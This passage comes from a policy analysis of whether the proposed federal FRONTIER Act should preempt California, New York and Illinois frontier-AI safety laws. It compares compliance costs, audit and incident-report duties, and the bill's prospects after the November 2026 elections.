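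Some parts of those laws might survive. Whistleblower protection and registration don't clearly belong to any of the three areas, and AB 1405 regulates auditors, not developers. California could also continue its lawsuit against OpenAI, which is based on general laws. Section 9 exempts state purchasing rules, so a state might still be able to require an audit from any developer that sells to its agencies.

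At a panel on December 1, 2026, Fiefia criticised the three-year limit in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. The sponsors' summary of section 9 mentions no expiry date, so the narrower preemption could last much longer.

### What different state rules cost

Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a safeguard, people in Utah will probably get it too, even though they can't vote in California. A large state can therefore set the rules for everyone. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border either, and even Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state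 lines.

The argument about cost should distinguish frontier laws from other state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, but that count covers AI laws of every kind. When CCIA published it in November 2025, SB 53 was the only one of the three frontier laws that a governor had signed.

The three laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds, ten framework topics, and definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. Once all three apply in full, a large developer's duties will differ from law to law in seven main ways.

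| Duty | Strictest version | What it takes to follow that version everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | New York: "in detail" | One longer document |
| Incident reports | New York and Illinois: 72 hours | Faster reports to California |
| Internal-use summaries | New York and Illinois: the state must agree to a different schedule | Nothing extra, if the company reports every three months |
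| Format of risk summaries | Illinois: machine-readable | One more file |
| Registration | Illinois: yearly | Filings in two states |
| Whistleblowers | California and Illinois: protection and an internal channel | The same channel for all staff |
| Outside audit | Illinois: yearly | The auditor's fee |

These duties don't conflict, so Larkfield can obey all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. Only the audit is expensive, and Larkfield would also have to pay for one under the FRONTIER Act.

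What Larkfield would save under a single law is mostly duplicate paperwork. It sends 12 quarterly summaries a year where one government would need four. If a lawyer spends ten hours on each of the other eight, at $500 an hour, they cost

8 × 10 × $500 = $40,000 a year,

or 0.004 percent of the $1 billion that Larkfield spends on AI in an average year. The present laws therefore give the cost argument little support.

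The case for one national law could become much stronger. If 20 states each required a separate audit to a different standard, and each audit took three specialists at $500,000 apiece, the audits would cost $30 million a year. States could also make rules that contradict each other, such as one requiring a company to publish a security test that another requires it to keep secret. Matt Schruers of CCIA gave a similar example from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it.

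More state laws are likely. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

States can limit the cost without preemption. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match California's law, and all three states can already accept an equivalent federal incident report. They could also agree to accept one another's audits.

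### What a federal ceiling could remove

Illinois has an audit law because it didn't wait for Congress. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but Saxena found in September that none had reached the House floor. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", and the history of the audit clause supports him. Illinois enacted the clause in early July, and most of it appeared in the FRONTIER Act later that month. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, Congress would have had no such state law to copy.

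A federal ceiling would end state experiments in the areas it covers, and it could remove audits that Illinois has already required. Cartwell, the software company with high revenue but modest AI spending, would no longer need an audit, and Larkfield would need only the narrower federal audit.

The change could also leave a gap between state and federal duties. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives large developers a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, but the sponsors' summary mentions no delay for preemption under section 9. If preemption began at once, Larkfield might not be required to have an audit for up to a year. Congress could prevent this by keeping state laws in force until the federal duties begin.

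But the federal bill, unlike any state law, would require developers to report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt yet, require adequacy assessments for the very largest developers, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. Someone who cares most about these provisions could reasonably accept a ceiling on state laws to get them, especially if Obernolte and other Republicans would not support the bill without one.

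Butler suggested a common standard that states could still exceed. Congress would match the strongest protections that states have adopted, and courts would set aside a state rule only where it directly conflicted with federal law. Companies would then have little reason to fear existing state rules, since federal law would already require as much, but they could still face stricter ones later.

### The bill after the November elections

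The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill had three sponsors from each party. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine the bill with others in time for a floor vote in December. That same week, Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. The bill appears not to have had a hearing by early December.

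Democrats meanwhile won control of both chambers from January 2027. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with what she called "floor preemption", which would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. The revision would also expand incident reporting and add rules on AI systems that build other models. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on.

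If the federal law is a floor, someone has to decide which law is more protective. California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is clearly weaker than the federal 72 hours. The audits are harder to rank, because the Illinois auditor checks more subjects while the federal auditor gets better access to staff and systems. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, Larkfield might have to commission a federal audit and add the subjects that only Illinois covers. If they compared each audit as a whole, the Illinois audit might no longer be required. Trahan's summary came without the full text of the bill, so it was unclear which method she intended.

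A floor could still fail to become law despite the new majorities. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January expires, so the sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to vote to end one. Trump, who has sought to override state AI laws, could also veto the bill. If every member voted, overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including up to 31 Republican representatives and at least 11 Republican senators. Trahan can probably get a bill through the House without Obernolte, but it would have a much better chance of becoming law with his support.
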